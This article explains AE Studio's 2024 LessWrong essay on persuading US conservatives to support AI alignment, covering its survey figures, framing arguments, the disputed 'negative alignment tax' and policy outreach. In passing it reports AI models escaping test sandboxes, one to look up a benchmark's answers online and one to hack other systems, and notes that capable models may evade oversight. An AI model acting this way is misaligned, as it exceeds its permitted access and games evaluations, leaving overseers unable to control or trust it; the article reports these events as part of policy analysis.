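# AE Studio's conservative case for AI alignment and the response on LessWrong

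## Who wrote the post and why they turned to conservatives

*Making a conservative case for alignment* is an essay on how to interest American conservatives in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and Philip Gubbins (who posts as phgubbins), of the software company AE Studio, published it on the online forum LessWrong on 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. They wrote for people who already worry about AI, and they argue that these readers should accept that Trump may be in office when the most consequential systems arrive, plan for that, and help take the case to Republican policymakers. The three had been testing their arguments on Republican lawmakers for some months, and they describe what seemed to work.

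Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. In this debate, it mostly means the narrower goal of keeping very capable AI from harming or disempowering humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People who fear AGI speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

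LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and AI risk. Many of its readers also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The movement supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, and its members call themselves EAs. The essay did well on LessWrong. The profile of Trent Hodgeson, an account that carries AE Studio's posts, lists it with 208 points and 67 comments. Two days later, the user Larks linked to it on the EA Forum, the movement's own site, where the link received 44 points and no comments.

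### AE Studio and the three authors

Rosenblatt founded AE Studio in 2016, after running a food delivery startup for five years. The company builds software for clients, and Ami Magazine's *Judd Rosenblatt // Agency Enterprise Studio* lists Walmart and Samsung among them. Rosenblatt told the magazine that he took no outside funding to keep control, and that he meant to put the profits into the company's own ventures. One aim of these ventures was to stop AI from killing everybody.

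In its own history, AE Studio says it began working in 2021 on brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a machine, hoping they would enhance human intelligence in time to help solve alignment. As OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession, the staff decided that the interfaces would probably come too late and began spending consulting profits directly on alignment research. They named their programme "neglected approaches", meaning research ideas that look promising but get little funding or attention. In the same history, the company lists "engaging conservatives as serious partners" among the riskier bets it urged on the field. This fits how the firm picks its technical projects, by looking for work that others neglect.

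AE Studio also stands to gain, because Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins recommend substantial government funding for neglected approaches to alignment, which is the work their employer does. They admit this in a footnote, saying they were at first disinclined to argue for such funding in Washington but changed course after people told them to be more direct. By late 2026 AE Studio was describing its alignment team as "independent and grant-funded" and advertising that three government procurement marketplaces had assessed its work as eligible for contracts. This interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it is a reason to discount the advice on funding more heavily than the advice on whom to talk to.

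Berg is the researcher among the three authors. He studied cognitive science at Yale, went through SERI MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers) in 2021, spent 2023 as a resident at Meta AI and has held a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA funder. Rosenblatt is AE Studio's chief executive.

Gubbins says that close friends got him into EA at Vanderbilt University, and that he did contract work for a few EA organisations before joining AE Studio, where he wants to support the alignment effort and learn from it. He has posted little on the EA Forum. Under his own name are a thread of brief remarks from August 2022, an essay titled "Marginal Reducetarianism" from January 2023, and a notice the next month that the donation project EA Giving Tuesday was going into hibernation. His profile also lists a 2024 AE Studio post calling for more research on AI consciousness. None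 of the titles concerns party politics. He also contributed to the survey that the post on conservatives relies on; Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) thank him for ideas and feedback in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

The essay does not show who wrote which part. Berg wrote all the signed replies to readers. Rosenblatt's views appear in comments under related AE Studio posts and in pre-election remarks on the EA Forum.

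### The argument for addressing conservatives

The authors give their reasons in two short opening paragraphs. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Trump and the Republican party will control the US government during a critical period for AGI.
2. Almost nobody among EAs and alignment researchers is conservative.
3. So hardly anyone in the field is working out how to reach conservatives, and the effort is unusually valuable.

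The argument follows a pattern familiar to effective altruists, who commonly rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. They reason that one more person adds most where few are already at work. Step 1 shows importance, and step 2 is supposed to show neglectedness. For tractability, the authors rely on their own meetings in Washington.

The political claim in step 1 proved correct, as Trump took office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. A LessWrong reader objected to the other claim, that the period would "almost certainly" be critical. Berg replied that they meant only that developments critical to AGI would happen during Trump's presidency, not that AGI itself would arrive then.

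That weaker reading is more consistent with what the field expected. When AE Studio polled alignment researchers in early 2024, most did not expect AGI within five years, meaning by roughly the end of Trump's term in January 2029. The weaker claim is also very easy to satisfy, since one could have said the same of several earlier presidencies. The argument still works, though, because anyone who wants the federal government to act on AI before 2029 will have to deal with a Republican president, whether or not AGI arrives during his term.

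Before the election, Rosenblatt gave a different reason for outreach to Republicans. In his EA Forum comments, he was "particularly concerned" about a victory for Kamala Harris, because Republicans in opposition might come to reject AI safety as another progressive cause. If Trump won, he thought, the administration might well lead on the issue and the party would follow. He compared this with vaccination, arguing that if Trump had won in 2020, Republicans would have seen "Trump's vaccine" and resisted it less. On this view, outreach to Republicans was worth doing whoever won, and the election changed the reason for it from preventing a partisan backlash to persuading the people in charge.

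### What the 98% figure measures

Step 2 is based on the authors' claim that more than 98% of the EAs and alignment researchers the company surveyed that year identified as "everything-other-than-conservative". The data come from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which appeared in May 2024 and covers about 375 people. About 125 were alignment researchers, and the other 250 or so were EAs who did not do technical alignment work.

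AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, using a simple online form, and promised to give $40 to a charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they held current grant funding, and EAs if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The donations came to $10,280, enough for 257 people, so around a third of the respondents must have fallen outside these definitions or named no charity. AE Studio mostly kept them in the analysis, and reports that stricter filters did not change the key results.

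Respondents could identify as progressive to varying degrees or conservative, choose among other views, or write in a label. Many wrote in a label, and AE Studio grouped those answers under "Other", "somewhat crudely" by its own account. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting progressives and conservatives.

| Group in AE Studio's survey | Respondents | Progressive | Conservative | Neither |
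|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAs outside technical alignment | about 250 | about 80% | 2 people (0.8%) | about 19% |
| Alignment researchers | about 125 | about 55% | 4 people (3.2%) | about 42% |
| Both together | about 375 | about 72% | 6 people (1.6%) | about 27% |

The headline figure is correct for the combined sample, but two thirds of that sample do not work on alignment. Among alignment researchers alone, the share of non-conservatives is closer to 97%. The combined sample also includes only six conservatives. If six more had responded, their share would have doubled to about 3%, though the essay's point would still have held.

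More than four in ten of the alignment researchers placed themselves on neither the left nor the right, so the 98% who were not conservative were not all left-wing. LessWrong, where the essay appeared, is more mixed still. In its *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest group at 33.9% of the about 165 people who answered the politics question, ahead of liberals at 27.3% and social democrats at 16.4%. Three people chose "conservative" and three chose "reactionary".

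On AE Studio's questions about moral values, both groups scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability. Scores on liberty, which includes resistance to excessive government control and support for a right to personal wealth, were spread around the middle, with alignment researchers leaning slightly towards liberty. A Republican who cares mainly about limited government would have more in common with them than one who cares mainly about religion and custom. The gap may be wider on policy than on identity. Over 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, whereas Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins tell conservatives that alignment does not require slowing down.

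AE Studio recruited its survey respondents on two forums, so the sample was self-selected. One LessWrong reader, who began the survey but found it long and gave up, suspected that those who finished were junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is a fair answer on seniority but doesn't address the self-selection. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, received 37 of the 93 donations from the alignment survey, which may mean that people connected to it responded in unusually large numbers.

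The EA sample drew a more pointed objection, about cause priorities rather than politics. AE Studio reported that EAs considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. Larger surveys had found the opposite among the most engaged EAs, and a critic on the EA Forum argued that AE Studio had overstated its result. AE Studio attributed the discrepancy to differences in sampling and question wording. If the sample was unrepresentative in its views on causes, it might also be unrepresentative in its politics.

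The EA Survey provides an independent check on AE Studio's political figures. *EA Survey 2022*, with 3,567 respondents, found that 76.6% of EAs were left-leaning and 2.9% right-leaning. In 2024, among 2,078 respondents, 70% were left-leaning, 4.5% right-leaning, 7.3% libertarian and 11.9% in the centre. "Right-leaning" is a broader label than "conservative", which explains some of the difference from AE Studio's 0.8%, but AE Studio's sample probably also included somewhat too few people on the right. Neither sample can be checked against a full list of EAs, because none exists, but the right is a very small minority in every count. AE Studio's four in 125 appears to be the only figure available for alignment researchers alone.

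### From few conservatives to neglected outreach

Step 3 is weaker than step 2 because AE Studio counted how many conservatives belong to the field, not how many people in the field talk to conservatives. A progressive researcher can brief a Republican senator, so step 3 also depends on non-conservatives doing this badly or not trying. Rosenblatt believed this was the case. Before the election, he wrote that few EAs can work out how a Republican thinks, and that many of them wrongly believe they can. He thought the few right-of-centre EAs he knew were better at planning for both parties because they had to understand their left-leaning colleagues to get along in the movement.

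This is plausible, but it is one man's judgement of his acquaintances. AE Studio's own survey gives it some support. EAs and alignment researchers repeatedly mispredicted the views of their own communities, and people who do that may well misjudge outsiders too. Six months before the election, the survey team also warned that the lack of conservatives in both communities could cause problems like those documented in academia, especially as policy advocacy became a bigger part of their work.

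A neglected area can also stop being neglected, and by 2026 others were studying how conservatives respond to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers messages tested that July and August on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial. One storyline in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It starts with present troubles such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turns to future catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports a June poll in which 78% of US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced systems, against 14% for no regulation. Voters also preferred mandatory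 standards to every other alternative offered.

These findings are about voters. A LessWrong reader asked how many ordinary conservatives the authors had talked to, and pointed out that the essay never mentions Christianity. Berg answered that they were aiming at policymakers and thinkers in Washington, who are not "median conservatives". Polls and focus groups are poor evidence of how many people are trying to persuade that smaller audience. AE Studio has continued to try, and reports working with senior officials on Capitol Hill, in the White House and across the defence agencies.

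## The arguments offered to conservatives

In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins offer four frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that tie it to values the audience already holds. Each frame depends on both a conservative value and a claim about AI. A person can accept the first while knowing almost nothing about how AI works. The third depends on a contested technical hypothesis, and the fourth draws on it.

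### Conserving what civilization has built

In the first frame, the three authors argue that conservatives want to preserve and build on the core institutions of civilization they inherited, and that alignment research does something similar by keeping new technology anchored to existing values. An AI that took control away from people would be about as radical a change as anyone could imagine, so people who distrust radical change have reason to oppose such an AI.

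This argument also depends on the claim that AI might really do such a thing. One LessWrong reader, a self-described severe sceptic of AI doom and a moderate who had been voting for conservatives, thought the appeal to values was obviously right, but wrote that conservatives generally consider the outcome incredibly unlikely. According to this reader, they have heard the left overstate other dangers, such as climate change, and they tune such warnings out. Appealing to their values gives them no reason to think the outcome is more likely.

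The same reader asked whose values an aligned AI would serve. To many conservatives, alignment looks like AI companies fitting their models to their own left-wing views instead of the user's wishes, and they see no reason to support that. Berg agreed that aligning a system to its user makes it better, and that the reader's two obstacles (the level of danger and the association with the left) described the bottlenecks well. So the frame works as a statement of values, but it persuades only people who already take the danger seriously and believe that "our values" includes theirs.

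### Thinking the unthinkable

Herman Kahn, a military strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, popularised the phrase "thinking the unthinkable" for the systematic study of nuclear war and its aftermath, which most people then refused to consider. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins present him as a model for facing AI risk. They appeal to hard-headedness about threats to the nation, which they contrast with attempts to make AI "woke" or to regulate innovation away. They also say that Kahn's attitude is intuitive to liberals and conservatives alike, so the frame is conservative mostly because of its Cold War setting.

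The argument from Kahn's example assumes that people can usefully analyse a catastrophe before it happens. They could for nuclear war, but as the sceptical reader pointed out, it was easy to convince people that nuclear weapons mattered because their power had already been demonstrated. Nobody has seen an AI disempower humanity, so analysts have to argue from much smaller events. There are more of these now than in 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an article for the news site The Next Web, that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to find a benchmark's answers online. An escape like this makes loss of control easier to picture, though it is nowhere near the scale of Hiroshima. Kahn's example is a good argument for studying the risk and planning for it, but it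 doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Alignment without a slowdown

The third argument is for people who value innovation and distrust regulation. AE Studio says a conservative approach to alignment requires neither slowing AI progress nor avoiding open-source releases. It calls for "lightweight governance" and a burst of research, with Bell Labs, the Space Race and the Manhattan Project as models. It also cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that Republicans may be better able to focus on the technical problem because they are less prone to "everything bagel" politics, the habit of loading a policy with unrelated goals.

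These arguments would be easy to accept if safety work also made AI better, and AE Studio acknowledges how much they depend on that. It says that if alignment research makes systems more useful and capable, then paying for it is an investment in American technological leadership. Near the end, it adds that many of its ideas seem "significantly more plausible" if "negative alignment taxes" materialise.

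The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's reference page *Alignment Tax* includes money, developer time, computing power and lost performance in this cost. In the best case, which the page calls "No Tax", alignment does not reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. In the worst case, "Max Tax", the system loses all its performance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and finding companies and governments willing to pay it. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins thought it a safe bet that a Republican government would not tolerate a significant tax, which would leave only the option of reducing it.

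AE Studio had described the kind of alignment method it hoped for in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in September 2024. It argued that because developers have such strong financial incentives to build more powerful AI, a safe method that reduces performance will tend to lose to an unsafe one that doesn't. Developers would be indifferent to a safe method that didn't affect performance. But if a method made systems both safer and more capable, even developers with no interest in safety would have to use it to keep up. In the ideal case, it would eliminate existential risk and be indispensable to anyone trying to build AGI. AE Studio called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and warned against advancing capabilities before such methods exist.

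Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. The resulting "base model" can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. In RLHF, people choose the better answer from each pair the model gives. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher. If the raters prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, a single round of training pushes the language model towards both.

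AE Studio pointed out that GPT-4 was far more useful and better behaved than its base model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and that every leading lab had adopted the method for competitive reasons. It also quoted Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, which found that alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. AE Studio's other examples included OpenAI's o1, which did four times better on a test of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). AE Studio credited this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but a reader noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 that way.

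RLHF is a less clear example than it looks because, as one reader of the September post pointed out, it trains models to do two things. Learning to answer requests makes a model more useful and arguably more dangerous, while learning to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and slightly less useful. The large gain in usefulness may come entirely from learning to answer requests, in which case learning to refuse still carries an ordinary positive tax. Another reader objected that RLHF trains away only the bad behaviour people can recognise, and so hides alignment failures. Berg answered that it was "empirically false" that RLHF had made current models less aligned, but he agreed that the method is far from perfect and won't scale. AE Studio therefore doesn't expect its best example of a negative tax to work on the systems it is most worried about.

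### The critique of the negative tax

The most detailed objection came from a LessWrong reader who supported the outreach to Republicans but thought it was wishful thinking to claim that no slowdown is needed. The reader argued that telling policymakers this sets up expectations that may not be met.

One objection was to treating alignment as a capability. In the passage AE Studio quoted, Anthropic's researchers described behaving in an aligned fashion as "just another capability". The critic replied that the ability to behave well is a capability, but the disposition to do so is not. (An accountant who gets better at the job becomes more able to keep honest books, but no more likely to.) While developers are still struggling to make systems understand and carry out what people want, safety and usefulness improve together. A superhuman system would understand what people want, and the problem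 would be getting it to act accordingly. The critic saw no reason to expect safety and usefulness to keep improving together at that point.

The critic also accused the authors of sliding between claims of very different strength:

1. Some alignment research improves capabilities.
2. All alignment research does.
3. Some body of research that would be enough to align superhuman systems does.
4. Some such body of research does, and researchers are likely to complete it.

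RLHF is evidence for the first claim. The promise to conservatives needs something like the fourth, because research that does not extend to aligning superhuman systems would leave the danger in place, however profitable it was. The critic was nearly certain that innovation would not deliver enough safety in time by this route, and asked whether the authors could state any version of the claim that they would give even a 5% chance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* offers some hopes, mainly that "prosocial" systems, built to count other agents' interests among their own goals, might be both safer and more competent, but it gives no evidence that they would be.

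The last objection is about definition. The critic understood the tax as a comparison between two minimum costs at the same level of capability:

tax = (lowest cost of an aligned system) − (lowest cost of any system)

Aligned systems are a subset of all systems, so the cheapest aligned system can't cost less than the cheapest system overall. The alignment tax therefore can't fall below zero. The table illustrates this with invented costs, in millions of dollars, for systems of equal capability.

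| Invented situation | Cheapest unaligned system | Cheapest aligned system | Cheapest system of any kind | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new alignment technique | 100 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| After the technique | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| After a rival strips out the safety | 75 | 80 | 75 | 5 |

In the second row, AE Studio would compare the aligned system at 80 with the unaligned one at 100 and report a tax of −20. The critic would say the tax is zero because the cheapest available system, which now costs 80, is aligned. Both would agree that developers save 20 by adopting the technique. LessWrong's definition compares an aligned system with "an unaligned alternative", which could allow a negative tax, although the page gives zero as the best case.

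The third row raises a practical problem as well as one of terminology, because in it a competitor has copied what made the technique efficient and dropped what made it safe. The aligned system is still much more efficient than anything available before, but there is again an advantage in cutting corners on safety. A negative tax in AE Studio's sense protects people only if the safety and the capability are hard to separate.

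Rosenblatt had addressed this in the September thread, where another reader had already argued that the tax couldn't go below zero. The reader gave the example of an AI agent that considers an action's consequences before taking it. Developers can have it check for effectiveness, ethics or both, and adding the ethical check always takes a little longer. Rosenblatt accepted that such techniques don't have a negative tax. He reserved the term for techniques, including RLHF, that improve alignment and capability together "by their very nature". When someone else argued that money spent on alignment is still a tax if it would buy more capability elsewhere, he replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. He worried that the exchange was becoming a dispute about definitions.

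A reader pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. Berg said this "definitely seems right", but argued that techniques improving both safety and usefulness would still draw developers away from more dangerous methods. This leaves little to dispute about the definition, but much about whether techniques that inseparably improve both exist and will work on superhuman systems.

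### What safety measures have cost

Researchers have since measured the tax in existing models, mostly by testing a model before and after safety training. Some of the results weaken AE Studio's argument. In *Safety Tax* (2025), two reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, lost about 15 points of reasoning accuracy after training on a set of refusals. A second training set reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The available remedies reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it.

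Newer methods improve safety with less loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ordinary safety training with training on examples adapted to resemble the model's own output. Ordinary training raised average safety scores above 98% but weakened reasoning, while the adapted examples achieved similar safety and left reasoning largely intact. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic data to the text from which a model first learns, and reported better alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. They also expect developers to prefer methods that sacrifice little capability, which is a more modest version of AE Studio's argument about incentives.

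*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, comes closest to supporting a negative tax. The three safest were all reasoning models, and the researchers credit the models' ability to reason and reflect on their answers. However, they found that further training, and training one model on another's outputs, may make models less safe unless developers make safety an explicit goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one harms the other.

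This evidence suggests that the alignment tax depends heavily on the method and that good methods can bring it close to zero, which is more encouraging than the 2025 results. But these experiments mostly concern refusals and benchmark scores. They don't test whether a system more capable than its developers would be disposed to obey them, so they don't answer the critic's main objection.

Moonshot deliberately gave up some capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reported that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The released model was still far better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. It also scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus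 5.5 at 66.4%. The precaution evidently didn't stop Moonshot from building a competitive product, though only a coding score for the version trained without the cuts could show whether they reduced coding ability. The precaution is also a safeguard against misuse by people, which is a different problem from an AI that pursues aims of its own.

Moonshot's reason for the cuts also bears on the promise about open source. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins support that promise in a footnote, quoting an argument that open models are very unlikely to do net harm *until* they push the frontier of capabilities themselves. Moonshot was releasing its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. It made the cuts to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By late 2026, then, an open model was close enough to the frontier,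 at least in coding, that its own developer worried about the condition in that footnote.

### Whether AI companies can avoid slowing down

The critic thought it highly likely that AI development would have to slow and that the most advanced systems would need serious regulation. Because people understand the risks so poorly, governments would probably have to choose between rules that are too strict and rules that are dangerously lax. The critic was content with very little regulation of less advanced systems. The critic offered odds of at least ten to one that Republicans would tolerate a significant alignment tax before researchers found a negative alignment tax for systems capable of causing an existential catastrophe on their own.

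Two years later, the alignment tax on the leading American companies included delays. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, at what it called "a real competitive cost". On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Cautious labs wouldn't need that protection if safety reliably made them more competitive.

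Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The delay is small, but Anthropic accepted it partly for the sake of alignment, despite strong commercial reasons to avoid it.

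Altman and Brockman also gave a reason for limits that better alignment research would not remove. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A conservative who supported alignment research on the promise that no slowdown would follow might reasonably feel misled on reading this. Governments can fund such research without first slowing anything down, and that narrower claim would have been safer to make.

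### Winning the race with China

The fourth frame appeals to national sovereignty and the wish to win. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins expected Trump to treat AGI as a race for America to finish first. They argue that winning would do America little good unless the system stayed under American control, because an unaligned AGI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AGI would. This is a good argument if AGI can escape its makers' control at all, and it uses the race, a familiar reason to hurry, as a reason to be careful.

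AE Studio wants the US to "lead aggressively" on capabilities and safety together, and expects that solving alignment first would produce systems that naturally outcompete unsafe ones. This again assumes a negative alignment tax, meaning that alignment work makes systems more capable. It doesn't establish that the US can be both careful and fast. If safety work slows development, a country in a close race has to decide how much of its lead to give up for it.

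AE Studio supports the aggressive approach with the "Pottinger Paradox", the idea that projecting strength gets better results from authoritarian leaders than seeking accommodation does. The name apparently refers to Matt Pottinger, who worked on China policy in Trump's first White House. AE Studio also believes that Xi Jinping may share its fears. It writes that Henry Kissinger travelled to Beijing shortly before his death to warn Xi about uncontrolled AI, and that Xi has since said AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable. In a footnote, it advises some skepticism about such statements but adds that several China experts think Xi is sincere. If those experts are right, Xi's worry is at least as good a reason to negotiate with China as to race it.

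One reader answered with a dialogue about the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve loses, but both do worst if neither swerves. Sophistico, who stands for the American hawks, has doubled his car's horsepower and tied a rock to the accelerator. He is sure he can steer away in time, as he always has. His friend Simplicio replies that the contest will tempt each driver to wait a little longer before swerving, until good steering can no longer prevent a crash. When Simplicio offers to talk to the other driver, Sophistico calls the idea ridiculous, because his rival is ruthless.

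The dialogue shows that the Pottinger Paradox assumes the other side will see a show of resolve and give way. In a game of chicken, such a show is fatal if both drivers try it. The reader also claimed that China was not playing at all, and that if the story continued, the other driver would ask "what race?" just before the crash. The reader gave no evidence for this, and Moonshot's record only partly fits it. The company voluntarily limited its model's hacking ability, but it also competes directly with the best American models, and the White House accused it in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. A company's ambitions also don't show what the Chinese government wants.

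The dialogue was a reply to a more conventional comment from a reader who admired AE Studio's outreach. This reader wrote that proposals for international AI governance often sound naive in Washington when they appeal to what is best for the world instead of to American interests. The reader also argued that being tough on China doesn't rule out signing agreements with it, and pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union and the first Trump administration brokered the Abraham Accords. In the reader's view, Republican leaders could accept a deal on AI if it clearly served US interests and could be suitably verified.

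Another reader thought these precedents irrelevant, because Reagan was dealing with a Soviet Union that was liberalising and close to collapse, and the Abraham Accords joined US partners against a common rival. Republicans also tend to be more hawkish than Democrats on China in particular, which should make them less willing to end a race against it. The objection weakens the precedents but does not show that a deal is impossible, and verification may be the harder condition to meet. Even Altman and Brockman, who addressed their proposal to AI companies rather than rival governments, did not say who would check that the labs kept to the limits.

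## Taking the case to Republican policymakers

AE Studio tested its arguments on Republicans, including House AI task force representatives, senior congressional staffers and influential think tank researchers, according to *Making a conservative case for alignment*. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins say that they are fairly new to policy and that their early methods worked better than they expected.

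### How the authors ran their meetings

The authors scatter their advice over several paragraphs. Put in order, it comes to six steps, which would probably take more than one meeting:

1. Approach as a genuine conservative. The authors say people were receptive when they came across as "authentically in-group", and they warn against feigning allegiance.
2. Explain the technical basics. These include how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, and scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers add data and computing power.
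3. Give concrete cases. The authors used security weaknesses at major AI labs and Chinese theft of intellectual property.
4. Wait. They wanted listeners to "feel the AGI" before hearing any specific proposal, and found that people need time to take in what it would mean.
5. Let the listener propose remedies. The suggestions they heard ranged from more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, to Pentagon preparations for AGI.
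6. Offer a research programme. When lawmakers asked how anyone could actually solve alignment, the authors proposed a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The sceptical LessWrong reader who had been voting for conservatives thought steps 1 and 5 were sound. People who are offered only one remedy, and dislike it, will reject the argument for it. The reader considered this good logic, since a false conclusion means that something in the argument is wrong. People who hear only the facts can accept them without agreeing to a policy. The reader also thought a genuine conservative would be more convincing, because listeners would worry less about a hidden agenda.

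AE Studio says that explaining the technology "consistently" led listeners to realise that it was a big deal. It doesn't say how many meetings it held, names nobody it met, and has no comparison group, such as lawmakers who heard the same explanation from a progressive. So its account can't show which of the six steps mattered. Staffers who accept a meeting about AGI are probably more curious than those who decline, and a visitor can easily mistake politeness for agreement. The proposal was also attractive, because it promised safety with economic competitiveness and no slowdown. Listeners' enthusiasm for that doesn't show how they would respond to a proposal that required real sacrifices.

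### A Manhattan Project for alignment

The proposed programme would combine fundamental research with "hits-based" funding of neglected approaches, which backs many long shots in the hope that a few succeed. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins give no budget and don't say which agency would run it. They found lawmakers receptive, and thought the idea did especially well when presented as a way to sustain American technological supremacy.

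The authors say the idea resonated "surprisingly well with conservatives", and in the same footnote they disclose that AE Studio has a stake in such funding. A report from someone without that interest would be better evidence.

One LessWrong reader who loved the outreach asked how to ensure that such a project would advance safety more than capabilities. The reader imagined members of Congress who sincerely cared about AI safety creating and funding the programme, then appointing a leader who turned out more hawkish than they expected. The name adds to the risk, since the original Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon. Four days after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A lawmaker who remembered only the words "Manhattan Project" from a meeting with AE Studio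 could easily have supported the commission's project instead.

AE Studio made more specific proposals in February 2025, in an essay that exists in two versions. The LessWrong version, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, recommends compute credits, grants or preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods. It also recommends using AI agents to automate alignment research, and requiring computing centres on federal land to reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment work. A reader asked whether the government could tell when AI companies were presenting capabilities work as safety work to collect the subsidies.

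The idea of a negative alignment tax makes this harder to detect. Officials might normally be suspicious of a safety project whose main result was a better product, but AE Studio argues that good alignment research often has that result. In one of the essay's ten examples, a model generates, recombines and refines its own answers, which makes it far more successful at complex planning tasks. Two others are training methods that improve mathematical reasoning. A company with no interest in safety would want all three, and could claim a subsidy for them. AE Studio would also reward companies for openly testing new safety techniques, which is easier to check, but it doesn't explain how officials should decide which techniques count.

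### One essay for two audiences

Rosenblatt's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (2025), the version on AE Studio's site, makes the same argument and the same three proposals, often in the same sentences. The table gives the main differences.

| Subject | LessWrong version | AE Studio's site |
|---|---|---|
| Main analogy | Solar and wind power, long dismissed as an expensive luxury | The F-16, a light fighter whose design military leaders first dismissed as naive |
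| Falling costs | Solar power, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 | Precision guidance, from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components |
| Model for incentives | Guaranteed prices for solar power | Defence procurement rules that reward cybersecurity |
| RLHF, in the main text | "a [clearly imperfect] alignment technique" | "an alignment technique" |
| Advice on conservatives | "treating them as equal partners" | "treating us conservatives as equal partners" |
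| Footnotes | Five | Two |

Most of these changes are ordinary tailoring to the audience. Both analogies make the point that a constraint that looks idealistic can lead to better performance, and a reader who dislikes talk of renewable energy loses little by hearing about fighter jets instead. The change from "them" to "us" isn't evidence of pretence, since Rosenblatt is the only person named on AE Studio's version and the 2024 essay had already described its authors as "conservative-leaning voices".

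The missing footnotes matter more. One of the three is about Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that switched to renewable energy in 2015 because it was cheaper. The example would have suited a conservative audience well, but it no longer fit once the analogy changed. The other two footnotes don't depend on the analogy. In one, AE Studio says that Washington's turn away from safety could be short-lived, and that a global pause may eventually become "entirely plausible". In the other, AE Studio says that methods like its ten examples are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", and that more capable models may get better at evading oversight.

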